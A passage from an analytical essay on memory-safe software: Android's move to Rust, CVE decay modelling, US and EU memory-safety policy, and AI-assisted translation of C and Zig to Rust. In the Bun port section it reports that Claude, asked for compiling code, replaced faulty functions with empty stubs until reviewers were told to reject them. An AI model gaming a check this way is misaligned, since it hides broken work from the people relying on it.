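Decay alone could have brought the count down to the projected 36 only if Android had stopped writing memory errors almost immediately and the shorter lifetime was correct. Three years into the move, only about a fifth of new native code was in Rust. The assumption of a steady fall to half is probably generous, and it still gives an expected count more than four times the projected one.

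The calculation is crude because it treats 2019 as a typical year. If reports were unusually high that year, the later fall would look steeper than it was. But one unusual year is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Google says the results were better than its simulation predicted, possibly because it was also working to make its C and C++ code safer.

That work included fuzzing and sanitizers such as AddressSanitizer. Google (2024) credits OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source projects, with helping to fix over 8,800 vulnerabilities across 850 projects. Running such tools on new C++ before release removes errors that would otherwise have reached a later bulletin. Defences that only make a flaw harder to exploit probably did less to lower the count. Google rates severity as if the platform's built-in protections were off, according to The Hacker News' *Google Fixes Android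 Video Decoder and IMS Flaws That Could Allow RCE* (2026), so a flaw that those protections block can still appear in a bulletin as serious.

Fewer reports could also mean that researchers looked less hard. Alexopoulos and colleagues mention earlier work in which discovery rates might have fallen for this reason. In Android, the number of other flaws rose from about 70 to 114 while memory errors fell, which is some evidence against this explanation. Researchers were evidently still looking, although they may have shifted their attention to flaws that had become easier to find.

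So the trend is weaker evidence for Rust than Google's account suggests. It shows that an organisation can cut memory errors sharply without rewriting its old code, but not how much of that cut others would get from the language alone.

### The decay depends on people hunting

Researchers can measure a vulnerability's lifetime only after someone has found and fixed it, so the lifetime figures leave out vulnerabilities that are still undiscovered. The true mean must therefore be longer than the measured one, by an unknown amount. For example, the measurements had missed the decades-old flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found.

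Better bug hunting can raise the measured lifetime of bugs. A new tool that finds ten-year-old bugs raises the average age of the bugs fixed that year, although the code is now safer. This may be one reason why Alexopoulos and colleagues found that lifetimes were increasing and that fuzzers had not significantly shortened the lifetimes of memory errors. They link the increase to the rising age of code in general and call for more research on the effect of fuzzers.

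The reason the flaws disappear matters most for a training halt. The rate 1/*L* combines the rate at which developers delete or replace code for ordinary reasons with the rate at which people and tools find the flaws in it. Suppose *L* is 2.5 years, so that 40 per cent of the remaining flaws disappear each year, with ordinary changes accounting for 10 percentage points and bug hunting for 30 (an invented split). If hunting falls by half, the total drops to 25 per cent and *L* rises to four years. Five-year-old code would eventually be only 3.5 times safer than new code, instead of 7.4 times.

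No one has published how much of the decline in Android's existing vulnerabilities comes from ordinary code turnover and how much from bug hunting. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that vulnerability lifetimes closely follow the general age of a project's code, which suggests that turnover matters a lot. They also found that vulnerable code disappears sooner than other code, so hunting must remove some vulnerabilities too. Google says vulnerabilities decrease exponentially once developers "turn off the tap" of new ones, but this happens only if people keep removing the existing ones.

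This is less of a problem during a halt than it sounds, because nearly all of Android's fall in memory-safety vulnerabilities came before AI models did much of the bug hunting. People and fuzzers produced the decay that Google measured between 2019 and 2024, and they would keep working under a halt on training or even on use. A halt would take away the chance to speed up the decay.

### One near miss in five million lines

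The rate of vulnerabilities in Android's Rust code is better evidence for Rust. By late 2025 Android had roughly 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines. Vander Stoep puts the historical rate for Android's C and C++ at about 1,000 per million lines and claims a reduction of more than 1,000 times. The claim is somewhat conservative, since the two rates differ by a factor of about 5,000.

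The one case was CVE-2025-48530, a buffer overflow in unsafe code in CrabbyAVIF, a library for the AVIF image format. Google caught it before any public release and gave it a CVE number so that the fix would get priority. Android's memory allocator, Scudo, would have turned the overflow into a crash anyway. The crash report did not make clear that an overflow was the cause, which slowed the diagnosis, and Google has since fixed the reporting.

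A rate based on a single find is very uncertain. The upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 5.6 expected finds, or 1.1 per million lines, which is still some 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++.

A more natural worry is that the Rust code is young and its flaws have had little time to surface. Android had 1.5 million lines of Rust in late 2022, so about 70 per cent of today's code is less than three years old, and the average age is perhaps two years. If flaws go unfound for 2.5 to 4.1 years on average, people would have found 39 to 55 per cent of those in code of that age. The true density might be two or three times the estimate. If researchers also looked at Rust a tenth as often because they expected to find nothing, the gap would shrink further, to a factor of about 200.

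The figure for C and C++ is harder to check because Vander Stoep does not explain where it comes from. It can't come from the bulletins alone, since even at the 2019 rate it would take more than four years of bulletins to list 1,000 memory errors, and Android has at least several million lines of C and C++. Google presumably included flaws that it caught before release. That would be the right comparison for a near miss that never shipped, but a breakdown of the figure would confirm whether Google included them.

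Unsafe code makes up about 4 per cent of Android's Rust, or some 200,000 lines. If those lines were as error-prone as C++, they would contain around 200 vulnerabilities. Vander Stoep suggests they contain fewer because an unsafe block leaves most of Rust's checks switched on, because programmers keep such blocks small and separate, and because reviewers read them more carefully. He admits Google doesn't know for sure.

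I am not confident in the exact multiple, but a reduction of at least a hundredfold seems safe to assume. Whether Rust removes 99 per cent of memory errors or 99.98 per cent makes little difference to a defender, because the vast majority of the remaining errors will be in the old code and any new C++ the team writes.

### Rollbacks and review times

Vander Stoep reports that Rust sped up development at Google, whereas security measures usually involve some sacrifice. That would matter during a halt, when a team short of people could hardly adopt a language that slowed it down. Rust changes needed about 20 per cent fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25 per cent less time in review. For medium and large changes, the rollback rate (how often a team has to withdraw a change after accepting it) was about a quarter of the C++ rate.

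To control for other differences, the comparison groups changes by size and includes only those from Google's own Android platform developers, many of whom write both languages. It also checks whether Rust's advantage faded over three years as more people adopted it, and the rollback rate kept falling. A line of Rust does slightly more than a line of C++, so matching changes by size should, if anything, favour C++.

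None of this controls for the age of the software being changed. Much of the Rust is in new components, while C++ changes are often to old ones that many other parts of the system rely on. Changes to such components probably fail more often in any language. Developers who chose Rust early may also have been unusually skilled or keen, even if many of them wrote C++ too. Factors like these surely explain some of the fourfold difference.

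The weaker claim that Rust did not slow an experienced team down is enough here. The data support it well, and they agree with a 2022 survey in which Google's engineers said Rust was easier to review and more likely to be correct.

### The bulletins of 2026

Google does not seem to have published a memory-safety share for 2026 yet, and the monthly bulletins are a poor substitute. *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports 25 flaws for October. *Google Issues Patches for Critical Android Flaw That Could Allow RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports 216 for November, 23 of which Google rated critical. Google disclosed another 85 on 1 December with a quarterly release of Android 17.

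The November total alone is higher than the roughly 150 that Google's figures imply for all of 2024. But that bulletin also includes flaws in chip makers' closed-source components, while Google's yearly series covers its own and open-source code in the Android platform. AI has also changed the pace of discovery, as Google Threat Intelligence Group found, so a higher count in 2026 does not mean that Android's developers started writing worse code.

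The worst flaw in November was a heap buffer overflow in a C++ file, FrameDecoder.cpp. It affects Android 14 through 17 and could let a remote attacker run code on a phone without any action by the user. December's flaws included an out-of-bounds write in the MPEG-2 video decoder and a race condition that could corrupt memory in the software for carrier voice services. Google rated only one of the 85 flaws critical, a permission bypass.

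So a remote attacker could still find serious memory errors in Android seven years after the move began. This is consistent with exponential decay, which never reaches zero, but even a few remaining errors can be enough to break into a phone.

The published counts also depend on what Google accepts as a vulnerability. Li-Yates (2026), in *justafewbugs*, describes 95 reports he sent to Google's reward programme for Android and its devices. He says Google closed eight of them as duplicates or as not being vulnerabilities, then later shipped fixes in the places he had identified. He is one researcher in a dispute over money, and a genuine duplicate should count only once. Even so, the counts can change if Google classifies reports differently, and the large number of AI-written reports gives it a reason to do so.

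Chrome is a harder test of the lifetimes because Google has used AI models to look for bugs in its code. Google's Chrome security team reported in a post, *Stronger with every update* (2026), that versions 149 and 150 fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. Those 23 versions took a little under two years, so Google had been fixing at most about 600 bugs a year. At the two-year mean lifetime that Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated for Chromium, that rate would imply a stock of no more than about 1,200 bugs, and versions 149 and 150 fixed nearly that many.

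It seems much more likely that the measured lifetimes were too short than that Chrome was almost out of vulnerabilities in July 2026, although the team's "security bugs" may include minor ones that never entered the catalogue behind the academic estimate. If later versions bring hundreds more, old C++ code is much more dangerous than Google assumes in arguing for leaving it alone. One bug that AI found was more than 13 years old. It let an attacker who had taken over a web page's process trick the browser into reading local files, which sounds like a logic flaw that Rust might not have prevented.

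Later Chrome figures will be hard to compare with these because outside researchers now have less reason to look for memory-safety bugs. After a surge in AI-driven reports, Google cut the base reward for such bugs in Chrome to $500 and began phasing out some bonuses, according to SecurityWeek.

### Who else could do this

Chrome's experience also suggests that Android's result may be hard for others to repeat. Chrome belongs to the same company and has the same money and access to the same experts, yet the vast majority of its code is still C++. The Chrome team describes the "velocity friction" of working in a new language, and is building a central toolkit so that Rust code can use Chromium's existing functions directly. Android's developers report that Rust makes them faster. Both accounts can be true, because the friction comes early, while developers still have to connect the new language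 to the old code.

Google paid for much of the work of connecting Rust and C++. It gave the Rust Foundation $1 million to improve how the two languages work together, developed tools for the same purpose and wrote its own Rust training course. Much of this is available to everyone, so a company that starts now will have an easier time than Android did in 2019. It will still have to retrain its developers and maintain code in two languages for years.

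Control over the code may matter more than money. Chrome has more than 2,300 third-party dependencies and ships about 1,700 of them to users in some form. Google can send their maintainers patches and funding but can't choose the language they write in. Nor could the Android team have moved the code for MediaTek's modem chips to Rust, though MediaTek described its critical flaws in November as out-of-bounds writes. Hospitals and water companies have even less control because they buy nearly all their software.

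The method also works best where there is a lot of new code. Android grew quickly, so a new language soon changed the kind of code its developers were adding. A mature library that gains only a few thousand lines a year has few new errors to prevent, and most of its risk is in existing code. If OpenSSL stopped all new memory errors today and its flaws kept their seven-year mean lifetime, about half of the old ones would remain in five years. With Android's mean lifetime of 2.5 years, 14 per cent would remain. Many volunteer projects cannot afford the bug hunting that helps Google keep these lifetimes short.

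Android's annual count of memory-safety vulnerabilities fell by 62 per cent in the first three years, from 223 to 85, with heavy spending on fuzzing alongside the new language. A company that waits for a halt before it starts will probably progress more slowly. One that began in 2023 would already have three years of safer code.

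## Government memory-safety roadmaps

In 2023, the cybersecurity agencies of five countries asked software makers to do roughly what Android had done. They wanted each company to publish a memory-safety roadmap, a plan with dates for removing memory-safety vulnerabilities from its products. US agencies later set a deadline of 1 January 2026, which has passed. There seems to be no official count of the companies that met it.

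### From a suggestion to a deadline

The first requests were mild. NSA's *Software Memory Safety* (2023) recommended memory-safe languages "when possible", and CISA said in an early blog post that companies "can" publish a roadmap to show commitment.

In December 2023, CISA made this a formal request in *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps*, written with the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity authorities of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies addressed executives as much as programmers, and wanted the chief executive or another business leader to sign the roadmap, because they saw memory safety as a problem of business strategy.

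The main evidence for the roadmaps was the large share of vulnerabilities that are memory errors: about 70 per cent at Microsoft between 2006 and 2018 and in Chromium, and 67 per cent of the zero-days that a Google team analysed for 2021. These figures are good evidence for a roadmap at a company that maintains a browser or an operating system, but a company that writes web applications in Java would have a far lower share. The figures are also getting old, and Microsoft's share has since fallen to 50 per cent, according to ITPro's *Want to build more secure software?* (2025).

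In February 2024 the White House added its support with *Back to the Building Blocks* (White House, 2024), a report from the National Cyber Director. One of the director's deputies traced five famous attacks, from the Morris worm of 1988 to the Blastpass exploit of 2023, to memory errors. The report urged the technical community to act but did not require it to. It also asked researchers for better ways to measure software security. The difficulty of measuring security also makes it hard to check a roadmap.

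In October 2024, CISA and the FBI published a list of practices they considered exceptionally risky for software used in critical infrastructure. The list included having an existing product in a memory-unsafe language without publishing a memory-safety roadmap by 1 January 2026, and starting a new product line in C or C++ when a memory-safe alternative was readily available.

CISA and the FBI revised *Product Security Bad Practices* (2025) after receiving 78 public comments. It recommends that software makers publish a memory-safety roadmap by the end of 2025, starting with the riskiest code, such as code that faces the network or performs encryption, and show that they are making a reasonable effort to follow it. The document is non-binding, and it exempts any product whose maker has announced that support will end before 2030. Planning a rewrite of software that will soon be retired makes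 little sense, but customers often keep using old products after support ends, and they will then get neither safer code nor patches.

The tone softened again in June 2025, when the NSA (2025) announced *Memory Safe Languages*, its joint guide with CISA, and urged organisations to consider whether such languages were "practical for their circumstances". Neither that announcement nor CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* mentioned the deadline, which was then six months away. The guide still encouraged roadmaps, as Information Security Buzz reported, and used Android as its example of success.

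### The six parts of a roadmap

CISA and its partners asked for six things in a roadmap.

1. Phases with dates and outcomes. A company might compare languages, write one component as a trial, work out which of its unsafe code is most dangerous, and then rewrite that code. Dates let outsiders notice when the company falls behind. The third step matters because a team left to itself may rewrite whatever is easiest, rather than the code that reads data from strangers.
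2. A date after which all new code will be in a memory-safe language. This is the part that cuts the inflow of new flaws. It is a demanding promise, since Android was still adding almost as much C++ as Rust six years into its move.
3. A training plan. Developers have to learn to debug the new language and fit it into the company's build and testing systems, as well as write it. If they don't get time for this, they will probably go back to C++ whenever a release is late.
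4. A plan for external dependencies. Most products include open-source libraries, many of them in C or C++. A company could convert every line it wrote itself and still ship a product full of memory errors.
5. Regular public updates, perhaps every three or six months, with an account of what went well and badly. Other companies can learn from them, and customers can tell if the plan has quietly died.
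6. Better vulnerability reports. The company should label every CVE record with the type of coding error behind it. Otherwise nobody can work out what share of its flaws are memory errors, or whether that share is falling.

Every estimate of what memory safety can achieve depends on the last item, and the agencies complained that some notable companies don't do it well. CISA published a plan to improve CVE data in September 2026. Starks (2026) reported in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* that experts were sceptical, partly because CISA had not released the baseline figures needed to measure any improvement.

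The agencies suggested that companies start with small new projects rather than their hardest code, then replace one self-contained component at a time. The team can run the old and new versions side by side and retire the old one when their outputs consistently match. If a program is too hard to replace, the team can put a small memory-safe program in front of it that checks the size of every input. This wrapper leaves the old flaws in place but makes some of them harder to reach, and a team could finish one well within a halt of a year or two.

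### Legacy systems and third-party libraries

Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA and CISA Urge Adoption of Memory Safe Languages for Safety* lists the main difficulties with this approach that the agencies concede in the 2025 guide. Parts of an old system are often tightly coupled, meaning that they share data structures and rely on each other's internal details, so a team can't replace one without changing the others. Passing data between two languages can slow a program down. Many memory-safe languages still lack some of the tools that C programmers are used to having, and important third-party libraries may not exist in a memory-safe language.

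Third-party libraries are probably the biggest problem. Suppose a company writes a messaging app entirely in Rust but uses a C library to decode pictures. Rust's compiler does not check the library's code. If the library writes past the end of a buffer, it can corrupt the whole app's memory, including memory used by the Rust code. In 2023 CISA and its partners accepted that no project could rewrite all the widely used libraries "anytime soon", and that most developers would have to mix safe and unsafe languages for the foreseeable future.

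They made a similar concession about industrial controllers and other small devices, which have little memory and must respond within fixed times. Operators will want proof that a new language is reliable and fast enough, and their engineers will need tools that other programmers already have. For code that has to stay in C or C++, the 2025 guide recommends hardening instead. The US government also funds research into translating C into Rust automatically.

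These concessions matter more during a training halt because old C libraries are also where AI bug hunting has been most useful. Claude Mythos Preview found serious flaws in FFmpeg and wolfSSL, which are shared components that a company can't convert on its own. A roadmap therefore offers the least protection for some of the code where defenders would most miss having better models.

### What happened after the deadline

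The best available account of compliance is weak evidence, since it comes from a developer's research notes for a programming-language project. The developer, tamnd, wrote in May 2026 that CISA had issued no scorecard of roadmaps, did not verify companies' commitments and had no power to enforce them. tamnd described compliance as inconsistent and named Cloudflare, Fortinet and BeyondTrust as companies whose progress reports refer to memory-safety roadmaps, but three examples are too few to estimate a total.

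The number of companies that signed CISA's voluntary Secure by Design Pledge is easier to find. It rose from around 70 in May 2024 to more than 180, according to ITPro's *Software vendors are flocking to CISA’s Secure by Design Pledge*, and to roughly 300 by 2026 in tamnd's notes. This is a poor substitute for a count of roadmaps because only one of the pledge's seven goals is about reducing whole classes of vulnerability. CISA and the FBI cite that goal under database and command injection as well as memory safety, so a company could make real progress on it without changing its C++ code.

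A company could make progress on memory safety and still be exposed to other kinds of bugs. BeyondTrust, one of the companies with a progress report, had a command injection flaw in its remote-access software that AI found and attackers later exploited.

CISA lost the people running the programme before the deadline. Jack Cable left in January 2025, and Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek announced their departures on 21 April, according to MeriTalk's *Former CISA Officials to Continue Secure by Design Efforts at IST*. CyberScoop's *Multiple top CISA officials behind ‘Secure by Design’ resign* reported that the agency was undergoing severe cuts to its staff and resources at the time. CISA's acting director said the agency remained committed to the Secure by Design principles, although its approach would "evolve". Lord and Zabierek moved to a think tank and have now set up their own software safety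 organisation, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in November in *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*.

In August 2026 CISA published a review of vulnerabilities from fiscal years 2024 and 2025 that again told software makers to eliminate common bug classes and publish roadmaps for the rest. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) reports that 41.5 per cent of the entries in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities belong to types of flaw that have been among the 25 most dangerous nearly every year since 2019. These types include injection and access-control flaws as well as memory errors. The article also points out that CISA doesn't explain why years of voluntary pledges have achieved so little.

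The review covers fiscal year 2025, which ended three months before the deadline, so it can't show whether roadmaps work. But its figures suggest that companies were not fixing the underlying problems on their own. An outside expert quoted by SecurityBrief also concluded that companies were still not following the guidance "at scale".

Newer programmes in the US put more effort into repairing individual flaws. In June 2026, the Linux Foundation launched Akrites, through which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others will coordinate the repair and disclosure of vulnerabilities in critical open-source software (Linux Foundation, 2026). A month later, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse to share and patch flaws found by AI (Hale, 2026). Both are reasonable responses to the backlog of unpatched findings and would still have plenty to do in a halt, but neither stops developers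 from writing new memory errors.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union has chosen binding law. The Cyber Resilience Act, in force since December 2024, covers most hardware and software products sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product has had to warn the authorities within 24 hours and provide more detail within 72 hours.

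The main duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess the risks of each product, sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and provide security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. They must also list the product's software components and take due care when they include third-party components. Fines for the most serious violations can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

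The Act doesn't require a memory-safe language or a roadmap. Its closest requirements are to limit a product's attack surface (the places where an attacker can try to get in) and to use suitable techniques for reducing the harm from an attack. A company could probably comply with a new product written in C++ if it tested the code thoroughly, hardened it and patched it quickly. A regulator might one day argue that C++ is no longer acceptable for new internet-facing code, but the Act doesn't have to be read that way.

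The US government rightly recommends memory-safe languages but does not enforce that guidance. The EU can enforce its rules, but they let manufacturers choose the programming language.

The Act also has limited effect on old flaws. Products on the market before December 2027 are exempt from its main requirements unless their makers modify them substantially, though the reporting duties still apply. The Act mostly does not apply to volunteers who give their software away, and the foundations that support such projects have lighter duties and face no fines.

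A training halt would weaken one of the Act's main incentives. The Act bans selling products with *known* exploitable vulnerabilities. As AI models find more flaws, this ban becomes harder to satisfy, which gives companies a reason to write code with fewer of them. If discovery slows, companies can comply more easily without making their code any safer. A rule about which languages new code can be written in would avoid this problem, because compliance wouldn't depend on whether anyone had found vulnerabilities.

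### Procurement, liability and money for maintainers

If states agreed to a halt, procurement would probably be their quickest way to get more roadmaps. A government can make a roadmap a condition of its own contracts without regulating the whole industry. CISA already advises buyers to ask which classes of vulnerability a supplier has eliminated, and to put security requirements in the contract. The US Defense Department's Software Fast Track offers the milder incentive of quicker security approval for products that follow Secure by Design, according to tamnd.

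A supplier can write a respectable roadmap in a few weeks and then ignore it, and few buyers could tell. Google has proposed a standard with measurable levels of memory safety, which would specify the result (such as freedom from buffer overflows and uses after free) but leave the method open. MIT's *Memory safety is at a tipping point* describes a similar call from 21 security experts. Google has already spent years moving Android to Rust, so it would find such a standard easier to meet than many of its competitors would. The details therefore need close scrutiny, but the basic idea is sound. Before the full standard is ready, a government could write a simple version into contracts that bans new components in C or C++ after a given date, with any exceptions published.

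Liability would reach companies that don't sell to governments. *CISA updates bad practices guide for product security based on stakeholder input* (Livesay, 2025) reports that people in the industry already saw the list of bad practices as a possible starting point for a liability regime. A company that might have to pay for the damage its memory errors cause would have a strong reason to prevent them. But lawmakers would have to pass a liability law, and courts would need years to establish what it required, so most of the benefit in a short halt would have to come from companies acting early for fear of being held liable.

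Liability could also make companies less open. If a company promises in its roadmap to replace a dangerous component by 2027, and a customer's data leaks through that component in 2028, the customer can use the roadmap as evidence against the company. A sensible law would protect companies that publish honest plans and make real progress on them. Without this protection, lawyers will tell their clients to publish as little as possible.

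Contracts and lawsuits do little to improve a library that three volunteers maintain in their spare time, and the obvious remedy is funding. Prossimo, a non-profit project, has been working on memory-safe versions of critical internet software for years. *White House, Craig Newmark Support Memory Safe Software* (Gran, 2024) describes the project's backing from a private philanthropist. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, proposes that large companies also release some of their own Rust libraries and tools, which would save smaller projects from building them.

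Governments could expand this kind of funding within months of a halt, because the organisations already exist, but the supply of qualified people would grow more slowly. Rewriting an old C library takes somebody who understands both its code and Rust, and often the only people who know the code well are maintainers already struggling with a queue of bug reports.

### Objections about cost and skills

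The most common objection is cost. Replacing a large C++ program can take many years, and a company has to maintain the old version in the meantime. CISA and its partners admit the investment is significant but argue that it pays off. Memory errors are among the hardest bugs to diagnose, so they often pull the most senior developers away from other work, and each emergency release also takes the time of testers and support staff. The agencies add that a company can convert its code gradually.

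This is a good reply for new code, where the extra cost is mostly training. It is weaker for old code, because the company pays for the rewrite now and collects the savings over many years. Much of the saving goes to customers, who no longer have to install urgent patches or recover from break-ins. A company that considers only its own costs and savings will therefore do less than would be best for everyone, which may explain why voluntary pledges have underdelivered.

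The other main objection is that there aren't enough people with the right skills. The agencies answer that companies don't need to find experienced Rust programmers. Some companies have done well by hiring programmers who know several languages, often including C and C++, and giving them a mentor and an intensive course. Google's experience with Android supports this, although Google could afford to write its own training course.

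Universities might eventually supply more graduates who know memory-safe languages, but they respond slowly to employers' demand, and a student who starts a degree when a halt begins may not finish before it ends. Consumer Reports' *Memory Safety Convening Report* adds that some programmers dislike the languages and some managers distrust the tools, especially when they need new tools for every platform they support. The report's suggested reply is that the languages make programmers think through things they should consider anyway, which is true but unlikely to persuade managers whose concern is whether the tools work.

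### The cost of starting late

The model of stock and inflow gives a rough estimate of how much a delayed start matters. I assume that once companies begin, their yearly inflow of new memory errors falls steadily to half its old level over five years, as assumed earlier for Android, and that flaws last between 2.5 and 4.1 years on average. The table compares companies that are ready to begin on the first day of a halt with companies that first need time, which I guess to be 18 months, to agree on rules, train staff and choose their first projects.

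| Fall in the stock of memory errors | After 3 years of a halt | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Companies begin on the first day | 9 to 13% | 21 to 28% |
| Companies begin after 18 months | 2 to 4% | 11 to 16% |

In a three-year halt, the delay removes about 70 per cent of the benefit. Android's memory errors fell faster than this model predicts, so the percentages may be too low for a company that also tests its old code heavily.

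A government that waits for a halt before making roadmaps compulsory will get very little from them unless the halt is long. If it thinks a halt is likely, it should now set a binding date after which new code must be memory-safe, starting with the software it buys. It should also check which of its suppliers published the roadmaps due by January 2026.

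## Rewriting old C code in Rust with AI help

Rules about new code don't fix the C that is already running. Translating that C into Rust would remove most of its memory errors at once rather than gradually, including those nobody has found. This used to be too expensive. *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026) cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. In 2026, several teams used AI to translate large programs for well under a dollar a line, not counting the engineers' time.

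### Google's rewrite of giflib

Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* explains that the company's security team used AI to help rewrite giflib, a C library for GIF images, in Rust because of the risk of memory errors. An image library is a sensible place to start because it contains a parser (code that turns raw bytes into data a program can use) and anyone can send it a malicious file. Wallach, who manages a US military research programme on translating C, calls parsers the outer edge of every program's attack surface and suggests that hand-written ones are "arguably" behind 80 per cent of CVEs in C and C++.

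Google checked the translation with differential fuzzing, which runs two programs on the same generated inputs and compares what they do. For an image library, the fuzzer would give each GIF file to both the C decoder and the Rust decoder, and save any file for which they returned different pixels or errors. A programmer or a model then finds the cause, corrects the Rust and starts the fuzzer again.

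The old program serves as the specification, which helps when nobody wrote one. But when the two programs behave differently, the new code isn't always wrong. Suppose a GIF file declares a picture of 100 pixels and then supplies 200. The C decoder might write past its buffer and carry on, while the Rust decoder stops with an error. The Rust decoder is right, but somebody has to recognise that. A logic flaw copied from the C code is harder to catch, because both decoders give the same wrong answer and the fuzzer reports no difference.

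A careless test set-up can also hide a flaw. Runtime Verification, a software verification company, used differential fuzzing on a Linux kernel parser that had a known memory vulnerability. The parser counts some items to decide how much memory to reserve, then reads them again to fill that memory, and the vulnerability came from a mismatch between the two steps. Giving the parser an oversized buffer would have been simpler, but then the flaw could not have occurred in the test.

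InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the Rust version of giflib stayed compatible with the C version and kept its speed, but that the AI's translations still needed human oversight. A slower decoder would give users a reason to stay with C.

### Why literal translation gives unsafe Rust

Tools could convert C to Rust before language models could. The best known, C2Rust, applies fixed rules to one construct at a time. Its output behaves exactly like the original but makes extensive use of unsafe code (Nitin, Krishna and colleagues, 2025, *C2SaferRust*). Wallach gives the example of a three-line C program that greets the user by name. C2Rust turns it into more than 30 lines of Rust that still call C's own print function and still crash if the user gives no name. A hand-written version in safe Rust takes a few lines and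 handles the missing name.

The trouble is that C code leaves out information that Rust needs. Take this declaration:

```c
char *get_name(struct user *u);
```

It tells the compiler that the function returns the address of some text. It doesn't tell the compiler whether the caller must free that text later, or whether the text belongs to the user record and disappears along with it. C programmers learn this from a comment or by reading the function. Rust has a different type for each case:

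```rust
fn get_name(u: &User) -> String   // the caller owns a new piece of text
fn get_name(u: &User) -> &str     // the text still belongs to u
```

A tool that analyzes only one line can't choose between them, so it falls back on a raw pointer, Rust's equivalent of a C pointer, which a program can follow only in unsafe code. The result is valid Rust, but the compiler checks little more than a C compiler would.

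To produce idiomatic Rust, the kind an experienced Rust programmer would write, the translator has to work out what owns each piece of memory and how long it lasts. The evidence may be in a distant part of the code. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes a tool built at Intel and gives the example of a C data structure with a field that holds the address of data of an unspecified type. Only a separate search function shows that the data is a hash table. The tool looks for functions like this and gives them to the model along with the structure. GPT-5.6 Sol then inferred the right type in all ten tries. A wrong guess would have carried over into every function that uses the structure.

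Intel's tool translates one function or data structure at a time, starting with those that the others depend on. It begins each file with an instruction that makes the compiler reject unsafe code, and asks the model to try again until the code compiles. A thin wrapper, which may contain unsafe code, lets the remaining C code call the new Rust code, so the team can test the partly translated program after every step.

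Code translated into safe Rust can still behave incorrectly. To see how hard the repairs would be, the Intel team translated 112,000 lines of C from the command-line example for libgit2, a version-control library, without running its tests along the way. The result compiled with no unsafe code, but several commands crashed immediately. One cause was that the program compared two addresses instead of their contents. The model had also left some file functions as empty placeholders. A developer with an AI assistant spent eight hours and $6.50 fixing enough to run the official benchmark script and get exact results from one important command. *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (2025) similarly reports that developers needed about 4.5 hours on average to finish translations that had failed some of their tests.

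Some designs fit Rust poorly, however good the translator is. Ladybird's developers are moving only parts of their browser from C++ to Rust. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) explains that they had earlier rejected Rust because web pages rely on deep hierarchies of objects that don't suit its ownership rules.

### The Bun port

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its team wrote it mainly in Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer, as C does. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes how he ported 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in showing Anthropic's model Claude at its best.

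He first spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to how each Zig pattern should look in Rust. Agents then traced how the program used every field of every data structure and proposed how long each field's memory should last. Two more agents looked for faults in each proposal. The translating agents could then look up lifetimes in a table instead of guessing them file by file.

After a trial on three of the 1,448 files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, mostly using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Two copies reviewed everything a third wrote. None of the code worked at first, and reorganising it revealed about 16,000 compiler errors. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude began replacing faulty functions with empty ones, until he told the reviewers to reject such workarounds.

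The test suite made the port possible. It was written in TypeScript, so its over a million checks ran unchanged on the new version. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all platforms. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

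Sumner kept the Rust close to the Zig so that his team would recognise its own program, but this meant more unsafe code. In July, about 4 per cent of Bun's roughly 780,000 lines of Rust were inside unsafe blocks. Android has the same share, but many of Bun's blocks are leftovers from Zig. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), an AI-generated review from May, counted 13,365 unsafe blocks and estimated that developers could turn about 9,300 of them into safe code. The other 4,000 or so would stay, largely because Bun depends on C and C++ libraries. The audit also found functions that were declared safe but weren't. These are more worrying than the total number of unsafe blocks, because the compiler doesn't check calls to functions declared safe.

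Before Bun was ported to Rust, a memory error could start almost anywhere in half a million lines of Zig. Now it has to start in the unsafe code or in the C and C++ libraries, and developers can find every unsafe block with a text search. Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* therefore goes too far in taking the number of unsafe blocks as a sign that the port did not deliver memory safety.

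By July the team knew of 19 regressions (things that used to work and no longer did) and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig runs the code inside an assertion in every build, while Rust leaves debug assertions out of the version that users get. One such assertion contained a step that live reload needed, so live reload worked for developers but broke for users.

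In another regression, a temporary value in the port made part of a table much too small, which exposed an off-by-one error that Claude had copied from the Zig code. With the settings Bun used on Mac and Linux, Zig would have written past the end of the table, but Rust stopped the program.

The port also fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig version and made Bun 2 to 5 per cent faster. Kelley (2026), who created Zig, attributes the speedup in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* to an optimisation that Bun could have switched on in Zig. He may well be right, but defenders only need the port not to have slowed Bun down. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had used the Rust version since June, and Willison (2026) found evidence of it in his installation. *Bun 1.4* (2026) dates the stable release to 20 August, six weeks later than Sumner first promised.

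### TRACTOR and The Great Refactor

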